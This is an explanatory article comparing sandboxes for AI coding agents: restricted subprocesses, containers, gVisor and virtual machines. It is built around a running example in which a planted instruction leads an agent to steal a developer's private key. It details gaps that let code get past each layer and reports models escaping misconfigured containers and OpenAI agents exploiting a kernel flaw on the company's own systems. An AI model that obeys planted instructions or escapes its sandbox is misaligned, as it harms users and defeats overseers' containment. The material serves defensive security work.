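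However, Salaün lists several file operations that Landlock can't yet restrict, including reading a file's size and dates and changing its permissions. Landlock's rules also don't apply to files that were open before the restrictions took effect, so a carelessly written harness can pass a command an open file that the rules would have blocked. Network rules cover port numbers but not addresses, so if the developer allows port 443, the usual port for secure websites, the command can contact any secure website.

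Many Linux sandboxes therefore control the network with a namespace, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own view of some part of the system. A new network namespace has no connection to the outside. The harness can then provide a single route out, through a proxy that checks each destination. Bubblewrap, a small open-source tool, sets up namespaces for one command. It can also hide some folders from the command and make others read-only, so a sandbox can use Bubblewrap instead of Landlock, or alongside it, to restrict file access.

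macOS has its own mechanism, Seatbelt. A program starts a process with a profile of permitted operations, and the macOS kernel checks the process's actions against that profile. One profile can cover both files and network connections. On macOS, mistralrs also accepts settings for memory, processor time and number of processes, but Seatbelt does not enforce them.

With a seccomp filter, the Landlock rules above and an empty network namespace, the command in the running example can't open the key, and it couldn't send the key to the attacker even if it had it. If the developer adds a proxy that permits connections only to the package registry, the agent can download what the tests need.

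### Claude Code and Codex

The two best-known coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, build their sandboxes from the same parts but have different defaults. Codex's sandbox is on in the default permissions mode, whereas Claude Code's is off until the user enables it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex also starts with no network access and typically confines commands to the current workspace.

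| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | Bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp |
| Windows, without a Linux layer | No sandbox | Windows' own access controls |
| Network inside the sandbox | Approved hosts only, through a proxy | Off unless the user enables it |

The Linux entry for Codex comes from Vaughan (2026), who lists all three mechanisms. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, wrote that Landlock controlled file access and seccomp blocked network calls. OpenAI now instructs Linux users to install bubblewrap as well.

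Anthropic documents its own sandbox in more detail. When Claude Code runs a sandboxed command on Linux, bubblewrap puts the command in a network namespace with no outside connection. A proxy on the laptop, outside the sandbox, checks each requested hostname against a list of allowed hosts, which starts empty. If a command needs a host that isn't on the list, Claude Code normally asks the user for approval, but in one mode it asks a second model instead. The seccomp filter only blocks local sockets.

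Sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Even in the project folder, they can't change certain files, such as Claude Code's settings and the scripts that the version-control tool Git runs automatically. Otherwise a command could add code to them that would later run outside the sandbox.

Reading is much less restricted. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost any file on the computer, including those that hold credentials. In the running example, Claude Code's standard sandbox would let the command read the private key, and whether the command could then send it out would depend on the network rules. The developer can prevent the read by blocking access to the folder that holds her keys or to her whole home directory.

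For access tokens, Anthropic also offers masking. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real token only in requests to hosts the user has chosen. The command can use the token without holding it. This wouldn't work for a private key, because programs use the key to compute signatures and don't normally send it anywhere. The developer should block access to it instead.

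Some of Claude Code's actions bypass the sandbox. The sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, but the built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. If the planted instruction leads the model to request the key through the file-reading tool, a sandbox rule against reading it has no effect. Local tool servers also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, unless the user has disabled this. A developer who wants one boundary around everything has to put Claude Code itself in a sandbox, container or virtual machine.

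### What to do when a protection is missing

Older kernels lack some of these features, and some systems disable them, so every sandbox needs a policy for when it can't enforce all its rules. Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, where a program uses whichever Landlock features the kernel supports. By default, mistral.rs likewise skips protections that are unavailable. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands with no sandbox unless it is configured to exit. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock instead won't start on Linux versions before 6.12, because the Landlock version in those kernels lacks rules it depends on.

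Best effort makes sense for the programs Salaün mainly has in mind, which restrict themselves in case they have a bug. A photo viewer with half its protections is safer than one with none, and users would be annoyed if it refused to open. But people rely on an agent's sandbox when they decide to let the agent work unattended, so a developer who doesn't know the protections are absent may take risks she would otherwise have avoided. Refusing to start is therefore the better default for an agent's sandbox, and operators of Claude Code and mistral.rs can choose it.

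### Sandlock's division between fixed rules and a supervisor

Seccomp and Landlock apply rules written before the command starts, but an agent's needs change as it works. Installing a package requires network access, while the tests that follow may not need any. To handle this, Sandlock, which Wang and Zheng presented in May 2026, divides the work between the kernel and a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The kernel enforces every rule that doesn't depend on what the command does later, such as which folders it may read, and the supervisor decides the rest.

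The supervisor relies on seccomp's "notify" verdict. Suppose the agent's command tries to connect to a package registry:

1. The filter returns "notify", and the kernel holds the call.
2. The supervisor copies the destination address out of the command's memory.
3. It compares the copy with a list of permitted addresses, which Sandlock looked up from the host names when the sandbox started.
4. If the address is on the list, the supervisor obtains a duplicate of the command's socket and makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address.

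The command's original call never runs, so changing the address in memory after the check has no effect. This lets Sandlock restrict connections by destination, which neither a seccomp filter nor Landlock can do alone. When Sandlock can't enforce a rule without a race between the check and the call, it refuses the operation.

The harness can also tighten the rules during a run, for example by withdrawing network access for the rest of the session when the supervisor reports that the test program is about to start. Wang and Zheng warn against using program names as a barrier, since hostile code can rename a program or reimplement it. They use the name only as a signal to tighten rules that the kernel or supervisor then enforces.

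Sandlock can also make a command's file changes disposable by storing them separately. After the command runs, the harness decides whether to merge the changes into the project or discard them. Sandlock does not hold back network traffic this way, so discarding the changes does not undo any message the command has sent.

Wang and Zheng measured the cost on an ordinary six-core computer. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the time needed to start a trivial command. They also ran Redis, a database that makes very frequent system calls, and found no difference beyond normal variation:

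| Redis requests per second | No sandbox | Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Writing values | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Reading values | 73,900 | 74,200 |

These throughput figures are for Sandlock's default fixed rules, which leave most of the work to the kernel. Calls that go through the supervisor are slower. The median round trip in a small network exchange rose from 20 to 55 microseconds when the supervisor handled each message. The added delay would matter for a busy database but hardly for an agent, which often waits a second or more for the model's reply.

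There is less evidence on security. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted folders and connect to an unlisted host, and Sandlock passed all ten. These checks show that Sandlock enforces its rules when a program openly tries to break them, but not how well it resists a program designed to defeat it. The supervisor is new code that has to process requests from such programs, and it is part of the trusted computing base, along with the host's kernel.

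### The advocates' case

Much of the appeal is convenience. A container or virtual machine needs its own copy of the compiler, the packages and their settings, which somebody has to keep up to date. A restricted subprocess uses what is already on the laptop, so the agent tests code in the same environment as the developer. Anthropic promotes its sandbox as a way to limit an agent to chosen folders and hosts without having to manage a container. Wang and Zheng add that an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so even a modest delay per command becomes noticeable.

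Existing tools mostly work under these restrictions. Wang and Zheng ran unmodified Python, Node, make and pytest in Sandlock after granting each one access to the temporary folders it needed. In Claude Code's sandbox, however, Docker doesn't run, and most database drivers can't connect because they ignore the proxy. Users can exempt such commands from the sandbox, but an exempt command has the user's full access.

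The claim that administrator rights are unnecessary also has exceptions. It holds for Sandlock, which needs only seccomp and Landlock. But Bubblewrap relies on user namespaces, which Ubuntu has blocked for it by default since version 24.04. Anthropic tells users to add a system security profile that lets Bubblewrap use them, which may require the IT department on a company laptop.

The more important argument is that a harness can give each command its own rules, so that a package installer can reach the registry while the test suite has no network access. Wang and Zheng extend this to a chain of commands in which the first can read private files but can't use the network, and the second can use the network but can't read those files. An attacker who takes over either command with a hostile instruction gets only part of the access they need. The first command can still pass misleading or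 private data to the second, so the developer has to decide what may pass between them.

### The shared-kernel objection

Every part of this arrangement, including seccomp, Landlock and namespaces, depends on the host's kernel. A mistake in the rules for one of these three leaves the other two in place, but an attacker who takes control of the kernel through an allowed system call defeats them all.

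Some protections also expose more kernel code. Salaün explains that any process can create a user namespace and then has every administrative privilege within it. These privileges don't extend to the rest of the machine, but they let the process reach kernel code that ordinary programs can't. The latest version of Landlock can prevent a command from creating further namespaces, which removes this route once the sandbox is in place.

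Several builders of these sandboxes accept the objection for hostile code. Wang and Zheng, whose threat model excludes kernel flaws, recommend a microVM (a virtual machine with very few simulated devices) for services that run code from many untrusted customers. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to run agent-written code on isolated machines such as virtual machines. The mistralrs sandbox is meant to contain a confused or manipulated model, not a determined attacker who can choose arbitrary code. That distinction is hard to maintain if a stranger can plant a program alongside the instruction that manipulates the model, because the model may then run exactly the code a determined attacker chose.

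Advocates can reply that most attacks on a laptop, like the theft in the running example, don't need a kernel flaw. File and network rules stop that theft, whereas a virtual machine given the developer's home directory and unrestricted network access would not. Anthropic also reports that seccomp, gVisor and the hypervisor have been dependable in its products, and that the part that failed was a proxy it had written itself. This report is useful because Anthropic runs agents on a large scale, but it doesn't measure how often attackers tried to break each layer.

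The laptop's kernel receives security fixes with the rest of the operating system, while a separate sandbox product depends on its vendor to adopt each fix. Vaughan reports that Arrakis, a sandbox based on virtual machines, had stayed on the same hypervisor version for at least 471 days. An outdated virtual machine may be a weaker barrier than its design suggests. But an attacker must still get through a second layer, and even a fully updated kernel can contain unfixed flaws.

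Under the strict threat model, a restricted subprocess therefore needs a separate kernel around it. An operator can run the whole agent in a virtual machine and still restrict each command inside it, which keeps the precise rules and adds kernel separation. Running a restricted subprocess inside a container works less well. In an unprivileged container, Claude Code's Linux sandbox needs a compatibility mode that Anthropic says "considerably weakens security". Anthropic recommends this mode only when the container already provides the isolation the operator needs.

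## The case for containers

A restricted subprocess runs on the developer's own filesystem, with rules that block access to some files. A container also shares the host's kernel, but it starts with only the files someone has put in it, so the developer's private key is absent unless she adds it.

Docker is the best-known container software. Its main program, the Docker daemon, runs in the background, normally with administrator rights, and creates containers on request. Companies that run many containers across many machines often manage them with Kubernetes.

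### How Docker builds a container

Suppose the developer wants the agent to run the failing test in a container. She writes a short recipe that lists a base system, a version of Python and the packages the project needs. Docker turns the recipe into an image, a read-only set of files. When she starts a container, Docker adds an empty writable layer on top of the image. Any changes to the image's files go into this layer, which Docker deletes when she removes the container. She also mounts the project folder to make it available inside the container. Changes to that folder go directly to her disk.

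Docker then starts the command in a set of new namespaces, each of which gives it a separate view of one part of the system. Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types:

| Namespace | What its processes have to themselves |
|---|---|
| Mount | The tree of folders |
| PID | The list of running processes and their numbers |
| Network | Network devices, addresses and ports |
| IPC | Certain message queues and shared memory |
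| UTS | The machine's name |
| User | Account numbers |
| Cgroup | The view of resource groups |
| Time | The clocks that count from startup |

The path to the private key does not exist in the container's mount namespace. The PID namespace hides the harness, which runs outside the container, so a command inside has no process ID to pass to a debugging function. The network namespace is less restrictive, because Docker normally connects it to the outside through a virtual switch.

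Docker does not use a separate user namespace by default, so the container's administrator account, root, is also root on the host. Code that escapes the container while running as root could therefore act as root on the host. With a separate user namespace, the container's root account corresponds to an ordinary account on the host.

Control groups can limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container uses, and how many processes it starts. Docker sets no such limits by default, so a runaway test could slow down the whole laptop. According to Docker's security guide, control groups don't help keep one container away from another's data.

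Linux also divides the powers of root into about 40 capabilities, such as changing a file's owner or loading new code into the kernel. Red Hat lists the 14 that Docker leaves to a container's root account. A process in the container can't regain the others, even by starting a program that would normally run with administrator rights. Docker's guide recommends removing every capability the container's command doesn't need, and most test suites need none.

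Finally, Docker applies a seccomp filter by default. Its documentation describes the filter as a "moderately protective" allowlist that blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls. Some of the blocked calls affect things that namespaces don't separate, such as the system's date and time. Operators who move to Kubernetes can lose this protection without noticing. Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp* explains that containers there get the default filter only if their settings request it or the machine's configuration turns it on.

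Together, the parts provide some of the six isolation properties:

| Property | What supplies it | In a default Docker container |
|---|---|---|
| Memory separation | The kernel's normal separation of processes, the PID namespace and the removal of debugging powers | Yes |
| System-call confinement | The seccomp filter | Loosely, since it allows most calls |
| Kernel separation | Nothing | No |
| File and credential separation | The image and the mount namespace | Yes, except for folders and secrets the operator adds |
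| Network confinement | The network namespace, if the operator closes or filters its connection | No |
| Disposability | The writable layer | Yes, except for mounted folders |

### The advocates' case

A container image gives the agent the same environment on every machine. If a test fails on a developer's laptop because of an old package in the image, the agent will find the same package when it runs the image on a server. The image also helps with security, because the packages are already installed and the tests can often run without a network connection. An agent that installs packages as it works needs internet access.

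Containers are also easy to replace. If an agent installs the wrong packages or deletes system files while trying to fix a bug, the developer can remove the container and start another from the same image, usually in a few seconds. This makes it more reasonable to let the agent work alone, and Anthropic publishes a container for Claude Code so that it can run without asking for approval of each action.

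Containers also work with a very wide range of existing software. Developers already use them to test and deploy programs, so an agent's operator can often reuse a project's existing image. Much open-source agent software relies on ordinary Docker containers for this reason and for their speed.

Advocates consider containers adequate protection if the operator configures them well. Docker's security guide describes containers as "quite secure" by default, especially when the programs inside don't run as root. Docker also keeps a list of kernel flaws that its default settings have blocked. At least 14 of them involve the extra kernel code that user namespaces expose, and Docker's default filter stops programs in a container from creating new namespaces. Docker suggests that its defaults probably stop unknown flaws equally well, but this is a guess, and the list leaves out any flaws the defaults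 didn't block.

Tests with agents provide some more direct evidence. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), which the security company Escape sponsored, reports that agents escaped from misconfigured containers but not from hardened ones in any test, with or without gVisor. This supports the advocates' view that configuration matters a great deal, but it can't rule out kernel flaws that the agents didn't find.

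### Settings that remove the isolation

Privileged mode is a Docker option that gives a container every capability and access to the host's devices, and turns off the seccomp filter. Developers sometimes enable it to get a single capability, such as the power to mount file systems, which they may need to build a second sandbox inside the container. shayon.dev argues that the result is probably weaker than an ordinary container with no second sandbox, because the developer has removed several layers of protection to add one. Granting only the missing capability weakens the container less.

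Access to the Docker daemon is just as dangerous. A developer may want the agent to build images or start containers, and the simplest way is to let it send commands to the daemon. But the daemon can share any folder on the host with a new container and places no limits on what the container does there, so Docker advises giving this access only to trusted users. Docker's "rootless" mode runs the daemon under an ordinary account, but on the developer's laptop that account can still read her private key.

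The third danger is a writable host folder. If the developer mounts her home directory, the agent can read the key and change the scripts that run when she opens a terminal. A read-only mount prevents the changes but still exposes the key. Even the project folder carries some risk, because code in the container can alter a build script that the developer later runs on the host.

These mistakes matter more as models improve. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, reported in March that leading models could often break out of containers to which known weaknesses had been deliberately added. A later revision found that newer models did better than those first tested. Every container in the benchmark had a weakness, so the results don't show how often models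 would escape from a carefully configured container on an up-to-date kernel.

### One kernel for every container

Even carefully configured containers on the same machine share a kernel with each other and with the host, including its network code, file caches and memory allocation code. Every container may be able to reach a flaw in any of these. The site shayon.dev calls namespaces "visibility walls, not security boundaries" because they depend on that same kernel.

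On 29 April 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in the Linux kernel's cryptography code that had existed since about 2017. Code in a default container could reach the flaw and affect the host and other containers (Docker, 2026). Attack code was public before many Linux distributions had a fix, and Ubuntu still had none when Docker published its account on 27 May.

Docker responded by blocking the vulnerable feature in its seccomp filter. One older system call keeps its arguments in memory, where a filter can't read them, so Docker blocked that call entirely. This broke networking for many 32-bit programs. The next version restored the call and blocked the feature through AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux access-control systems that check an operation regardless of which system call requested it. On hosts that use neither, the restored call remained a route to the flaw until the operator updated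 the kernel.

One argument for containers is that operators protected most of theirs from the flaw by updating one program, days before some operators could get a new kernel. But the default settings had exposed the flaw for years, and Docker could block it only after someone disclosed it.

AI is also making kernel flaws cheaper to find. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws in OpenAI Research* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found 948 flaws that gave them administrator rights, at about $1,280 each. Docker's defaults probably prevent code in a container from reaching some of these flaws, but an attacker needs only one that is still reachable. Outside this research, OpenAI's agents also used a kernel flaw to gain extra rights on the company's own systems, according to *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* (Kovacs, 2026).

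The software that sets up containers adds to the trusted computing base. Docker normally starts each container with a program called runc. According to shayon.dev, one flaw in runc from 2024 and three from 2025 exposed the host's files to containers.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre accepts the shared-kernel objection. According to Marchand and colleagues' summary, it advises that a standard container is generally not a strong enough boundary by itself and that operators should use at least a virtual machine, with a container inside it. gVisor is the main alternative for operators who want to keep using containers directly.

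### How gVisor answers system calls

gVisor is an open-source program that takes the place of runc. The developer keeps her images and most of her Docker commands, but the programs in the container no longer make their system calls to the host's kernel. A user-space kernel called the Sentry answers them.

gVisor's introduction for security researchers gives a simple example. When a program asks for its own process number, gVisor intercepts the call, and the Sentry looks up the answer in its own table of processes. The call never reaches the host kernel's code for process numbers. By default, gVisor uses seccomp to intercept calls, so here seccomp redirects them instead of deciding which ones the host's kernel should carry out.

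Some requests do need something from the host. Suppose the Python script again prints the project's notes file, which is in the mounted project folder:

1. Python makes a system call to open the file, and gVisor passes the call to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry asks the Gofer, a separate helper process that manages the container's files.
3. The Gofer opens the file on the host and gives the Sentry access to it.
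4. When Python makes a second call to read the file, the Sentry makes its own read call to the host's kernel and copies the contents into the script's memory.

In the directfs configuration, the Sentry opens files itself, so the Gofer does less. With or without directfs, the script can't control the exact arguments that the host's kernel receives. Any attempt to read the private key fails because the key is not among the container's files.

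According to shayon.dev, gVisor's Sentry implements around 200 Linux system calls and uses roughly 70 of the host's. A seccomp filter limits it to those host calls, which cover tasks such as reading files that are already open and setting timers. The Sentry normally can't create network sockets on the host, according to gVisor's *Security Model*. It uses its own network code and exchanges packets with the host through a virtual network device.

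An attacker would therefore need one flaw to take control of the Sentry, and then a second in the part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can reach. This gives gVisor kernel separation. The two kernels share no code, so they are unlikely to have the same flaw. The Sentry is also much smaller than Linux, and its code is in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors common in Linux's C code. However, the Sentry has still had security flaws.

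gVisor gives no protection against attacks that happen before it starts. Google Cloud warned its customers about this in 2026, after the disclosure of flaws in containerd, a program that prepares containers on the host. gVisor also can't stop code from inferring secrets through the timing of the processor, and it relies on the host's control groups to limit resources. Nor does it correct a careless configuration. If the developer mounts her home directory and leaves the network open, the agent can steal her key from a gVisor container too.

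### What gVisor costs

Intercepting system calls takes time, which most slows programs that constantly read and write files or network data, such as a test suite that opens thousands of small files. A program that mostly calculates is little affected, because its ordinary instructions run directly on the processor. According to shayon.dev, gVisor is still usually fast enough for short scripts and tests.

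Some of the slowdown comes from a deliberate choice to use less memory. The kernel in a virtual machine often keeps its own copy of data it has read from disk so that it can reread the data quickly. The Sentry leaves more of this caching to the host, which avoids storing the data twice but slows some programs. gVisor also doesn't have to start a second Linux kernel or reserve a fixed amount of memory for each container.

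gVisor's other drawback is limited compatibility. Programs in the container can't use kernel features that the Sentry doesn't implement, and gVisor's developers deliberately leave out specialised ones. Common agent software now runs, though. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agent harnesses in gVisor, along with Chrome, Docker and a local model server that used Nvidia graphics processors.

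These programs needed a few workarounds to run inside gVisor. Docker needed additional network permissions, and a group of containers for collecting web pages needed fixed addresses because they couldn't find each other by name. Perot and Chen wrote their guide as a demonstration for gVisor's own website, so it shows that these programs can run but provides little evidence of how often others fail.

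### Two designs that use gVisor

claude.ai, for example, uses gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers. Before the launch, Anthropic focused most of its security work on network settings, authentication between internal services and the software that manages the containers. It reasoned that skilled attackers had been testing gVisor and seccomp for years, so it concentrated its reviews on the newer parts it had built itself. Its own proxy later failed in another product, which supports that choice.

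Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes a design for companies whose agents help to run Kubernetes systems. It assumes that an attacker has taken full control of the agent. When the agent needs to run code it has written, it gets a new sandbox with these settings:

| Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|
| gVisor | Keeps the code's system calls away from the host's kernel |
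| No Kubernetes access token | Denies the code a credential for controlling other containers |
| Ordinary account with no capabilities | Removes the powers of root |
| Read-only system files | Confines changes to a scratch folder |
| Image identified by its checksum | Prevents anyone from substituting another image under the same name |
| One processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary storage | Limits the damage from runaway code |
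| No outside network by default | Prevents the code from sending data out |

If a task needs the internet, the request first goes through an approval step, and a proxy then inspects the traffic. Each session has its own sandbox, so one user's files can't affect the next user's work. Kubernetes can shorten the wait for a sandbox by keeping a pool of them already started.

The design covers far more than the kernel, and a company could adopt most of it without gVisor. Podala Narasimha has not measured the design's cost or how well it resists attacks, so the case for it depends on how the individual settings work.

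### The running example in three containers

The developer's harness runs on her Linux laptop and sends each command to a container with the project folder mounted. The planted instruction again tells the agent to read her private key and send it to an outside address.

In a default container, the command can't find the key. But it can still reach the internet, so a different instruction could have it send the project's source code to the attacker. The developer can close this route and several others by starting the container with stricter options:

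```
docker run
  --rm                                delete the container afterwards
  --network none                      no network connection
  --user 1000                         an ordinary account, not root
  --cap-drop ALL                      no capabilities
  --security-opt no-new-privileges    no gaining rights from other programs
  --read-only                         no changes to the image's files
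  --tmpfs /tmp                        a temporary folder in memory
  --memory 2g --pids-limit 256        limits on memory and processes
  --volume <project folder>:/work     the project, with write access
```

Once she has installed gVisor, she can add it with one more option, `--runtime=runsc`. The results differ mainly in two rows:

| What the planted command tries | Default container | Hardened container | Hardened container with gVisor |
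|---|---|---|---|
| Read the private key | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Send the project's files to the attacker | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Change a project script that the developer later runs | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Take over the host through a flaw in its kernel | Possible | Possible, with fewer routes | Also requires a flaw in gVisor |

If a developer adds gVisor to the default container but leaves the network open, the project's files can still leak. To guard against altered scripts, she can give the agent a copy of the project and review the agent's changes before merging them.

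These results apply only to commands that run in the container, not to any file-reading tool that the harness runs directly on the laptop. The table also leaves out a layer that exists on a Mac, where Docker runs all its containers in one Linux virtual machine. A kernel flaw would give an attacker control of that virtual machine and any folders it shares with the Mac, but not immediately of the Mac itself.

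## The case for virtual machines

A virtual machine gives the agent's code its own kernel. If the code exploits a flaw to take control of that kernel, it controls only a simulated computer and still has to get through a second barrier to reach the host. For example, an attack through the kernel flaw disclosed in April 2026 would have compromised only the virtual machine's kernel.

On a Linux host, two pieces of software run the guest, which is everything inside the virtual machine. KVM, the hypervisor, is part of the host's kernel and controls the processor's virtualization features. The monitor is an ordinary program, such as QEMU or Firecracker, that sets up the guest's memory and simulates its disk, network card and other devices.

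### Two kernels on one processor

Processors with virtualization features have a guest mode, with one privilege level for the guest's programs and a higher one for its kernel. To start a guest, the monitor makes a system call to KVM, and the processor then executes the guest's instructions directly until some event returns control to the host (van Rijn and Rellermeyer, 2021, *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms*).

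The processor translates memory addresses in the guest using two sets of tables. The guest's kernel maintains the first set, which separates the guest's programs from one another. KVM maintains the second, which limits the guest to certain parts of the host's physical memory. The guest's kernel can't change the second set, so even an attacker who controls that kernel can't read the harness's memory on the host.

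Suppose the Python script that prints the project's notes file runs in a Firecracker virtual machine, with a copy of the project on the virtual disk:

1. Python makes a system call to open the file. The processor jumps into the guest's kernel without leaving guest mode, and the host's kernel plays no part.
2. The guest's kernel finds the file with its own file-system code. If the contents are already in the guest's memory, it copies them to the script and the host does nothing.
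3. Otherwise, the guest's kernel writes a request for certain disk blocks into memory that Firecracker can read, and signals the virtual disk. The signal forces the processor out of guest mode, and KVM alerts Firecracker.
4. Firecracker makes system calls to the host's kernel to read those blocks from a file that holds the whole virtual disk. It puts them in the guest's memory.
5. KVM sends the guest a simulated interrupt, and the guest's kernel passes the data to the script.

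Control also passes to the host when the guest executes certain privileged instructions, uses memory the host hasn't supplied yet, or is running when a physical device sends an interrupt. KVM handles many of these events without involving the monitor.

This arrangement provides memory separation and kernel separation, but not system-call confinement. The script can make any system call that the guest's kernel supports unless the operator adds a filter inside the guest. The filter is less urgent than in a container, because the calls don't reach the host directly. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) counts this as a major advantage. Securing a container requires blocking system calls, which risks breaking programs, whereas a guest's kernel can offer every feature without weakening the boundary.

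### What still has to work correctly

The trusted computing base includes the processor, KVM, the monitor and the parts of the host's kernel that KVM and the monitor use. Advocates often argue that this is much less code than a container depends on. In *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*, Huici puts the amount at roughly 250,000 lines for a virtual machine and 40 million for a container. Huici runs Unikraft, which sells a platform based on virtual machines.

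That comparison exaggerates the difference. The figure for virtual machines covers only the hypervisor and leaves out the monitor and the rest of the host's kernel. The figure for containers covers all of Linux's source code, much of which is drivers for hardware that a given computer doesn't have. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) counted 806,318 lines in the kernel it tested.

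Firecracker relies on Linux to schedule work, manage memory and carry data to and from the disk. Agache and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore "inherits a larger trusted compute base", but they preferred this to writing new versions of components that can take decades to get right.

### QEMU and Firecracker

The monitor has to process requests from a guest that may be hostile, so flaws in its simulated devices are a serious risk. According to QEMU's security documentation, such a flaw could let a guest run code in the QEMU process with that process's rights on the host. Operators can reduce the danger by simulating fewer devices and limiting the monitor's rights.

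QEMU is a virtual machine monitor that can simulate many kinds of computer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for many customers on shared machines. Firecracker has no sound, video or USB devices and can't run Windows.

| | QEMU | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated devices | More than 40 | Four kinds in 2020: network, disk, serial port and part of a keyboard controller |
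| Lines of code around 2020 | More than 1.4 million | About 50,000 |
| Main language | C | Rust, which prevents many memory errors |
| System calls | Up to 270 needed | 24 allowed in 2020, 55 in a version tested in 2026 |
| Restricted account and file view | Depends on how the operator starts it | Set up by a companion program, the jailer |

Before the guest starts, the jailer gives Firecracker a file system containing little besides its own program and the virtual disk. It also puts Firecracker in separate process and network namespaces, removes its privileges and applies a seccomp filter. The same techniques restrict subprocesses and containers, but here they confine the monitor, so a guest that took over Firecracker would still have to get past them. They help less against a flaw in KVM, which could put an attacker directly in the host's kernel.

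Firecracker gives the guest a virtual disk and doesn't let it open the host's folders. Agache and colleagues chose this for security, because file-system code is large and complex, while the code for a virtual disk only needs to read and write numbered blocks. A developer who wants the agent to edit her project in place needs a different virtual machine monitor or another way to share files.

Since 2020, Firecracker has added optional devices for random numbers, persistent memory and direct communication with the host, and separate seccomp filters for its different threads. According to the project's documentation, new versions typically appear every month or two. The project also publishes a recommended host configuration, since no monitor can make up for a badly configured host.

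Cloud Hypervisor, another monitor written in Rust, has 16 devices in van Rijn and Rellermeyer's comparison, which puts it between the two. Huici points out that the "micro" in "microVM" refers to a small monitor like these, not the guest, so a full 10-gigabyte Ubuntu system running under Firecracker is still a microVM.

### Kata Containers

Kata Containers lets operators keep their container images and tools but run each container in a virtual machine. It grew out of Intel's Clear Containers project in 2017, according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025).

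When an operator starts a container, Kata first starts a virtual machine with a stripped-down Linux kernel. A small program in the guest then creates the namespaces and resource limits and runs the container's command. Code that escapes from the container reaches the guest's kernel and still has to escape from the virtual machine.

Kata relies on a separate monitor, and the hosting company Northflank lists Cloud Hypervisor, Firecracker and QEMU as options. The strength of the boundary therefore depends partly on which monitor the operator chooses. Kubernetes manages the resulting virtual machine like an ordinary container. In the version that van Rijn and Rellermeyer studied, the host also shared the image's files with the guest as a folder, a kind of sharing that Firecracker's designers avoided.

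### How much of the host's kernel a guest uses

Virtual machines have their own kernels, and three studies have measured in different ways whether they therefore use much less of the host's. The results are less clear than advocates of virtual machines might like.

Anjali and colleagues ran processor, memory, network and file benchmarks and recorded which lines of the host's kernel ran at least once:

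| | Ordinary process | Firecracker | Container | gVisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of host-kernel code | 63,163 | 77,392 | 90,595 | 91,161 |
| Share of the kernel | 7.8% | 9.6% | 11.2% | 11.3% |

Firecracker used more of the host kernel's code than a process with no isolation did, partly because KVM is itself kernel code. But it used the kernel less often. In the memory benchmark, a central function for allocating memory ran more than a million times with a container and 3,741 times with Firecracker. The gVisor result comes from an older configuration that also used KVM.

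van Rijn and Rellermeyer traced calls to functions in the host's kernel and gave more weight to functions that attackers were more likely to exploit. Firecracker called into the host's kernel most often of all the platforms they tested. Kata and gVisor also scored worse than ordinary containers, while Cloud Hypervisor made very few calls.

The most recent study counted system calls. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, ran a light and a heavy workload in five sandbox products and recorded how many different system calls the isolation software made to the host:

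| Software that makes the calls | Light workload | Heavy workload |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hypervisor | 5 | 8 |
| Firecracker | 13 | 13 |
| libkrun, another small monitor | 22 | 25 |
| gVisor | 33 | 41 |
| runc, which starts ordinary containers | 57 | 62 |

Firecracker does best of the three isolation systems in the 2020 study, worst in the 2021 study and well in the 2026 study. One reason is that the studies counted different things. The 2026 study counts the system call that runs a guest as one call, even though it can execute a lot of KVM code. The earlier studies counted that code.

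All three studies show that a virtual machine still depends on the host's kernel. They provide much less evidence about how hard an attack would be, because each ran ordinary programs, whereas an attacker would look for rarely used features. Agache and colleagues cite earlier research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code. Code in a container can call many of the rarely used features directly, but code in a Firecracker guest can't. Even if guest code took over the monitor, the seccomp filter would allow it only 55 system calls.

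The number of permitted calls is therefore more informative than the number a benchmark uses. But Andronchik and Lokhmakov caution that a small set of reachable code can still have many bugs. Anjali and colleagues describe their measurements as only "a hint" about security, and van Rijn and Rellermeyer note that their score doesn't show how many layers an attacker has to defeat in turn. The main advantage of a virtual machine is that it adds such a layer, so none of these counts refutes the case for one.

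A separate kernel also hides more about the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked 28 pieces of information that might identify the machine. The container product revealed ten, including disk serial numbers, while gVisor revealed two and Firecracker none.

### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork uses a virtual machine on the user's computer. Its users mostly do office work, and Anthropic did not want to rely on them to judge whether a shell command was safe, so it chose a boundary that is always on.

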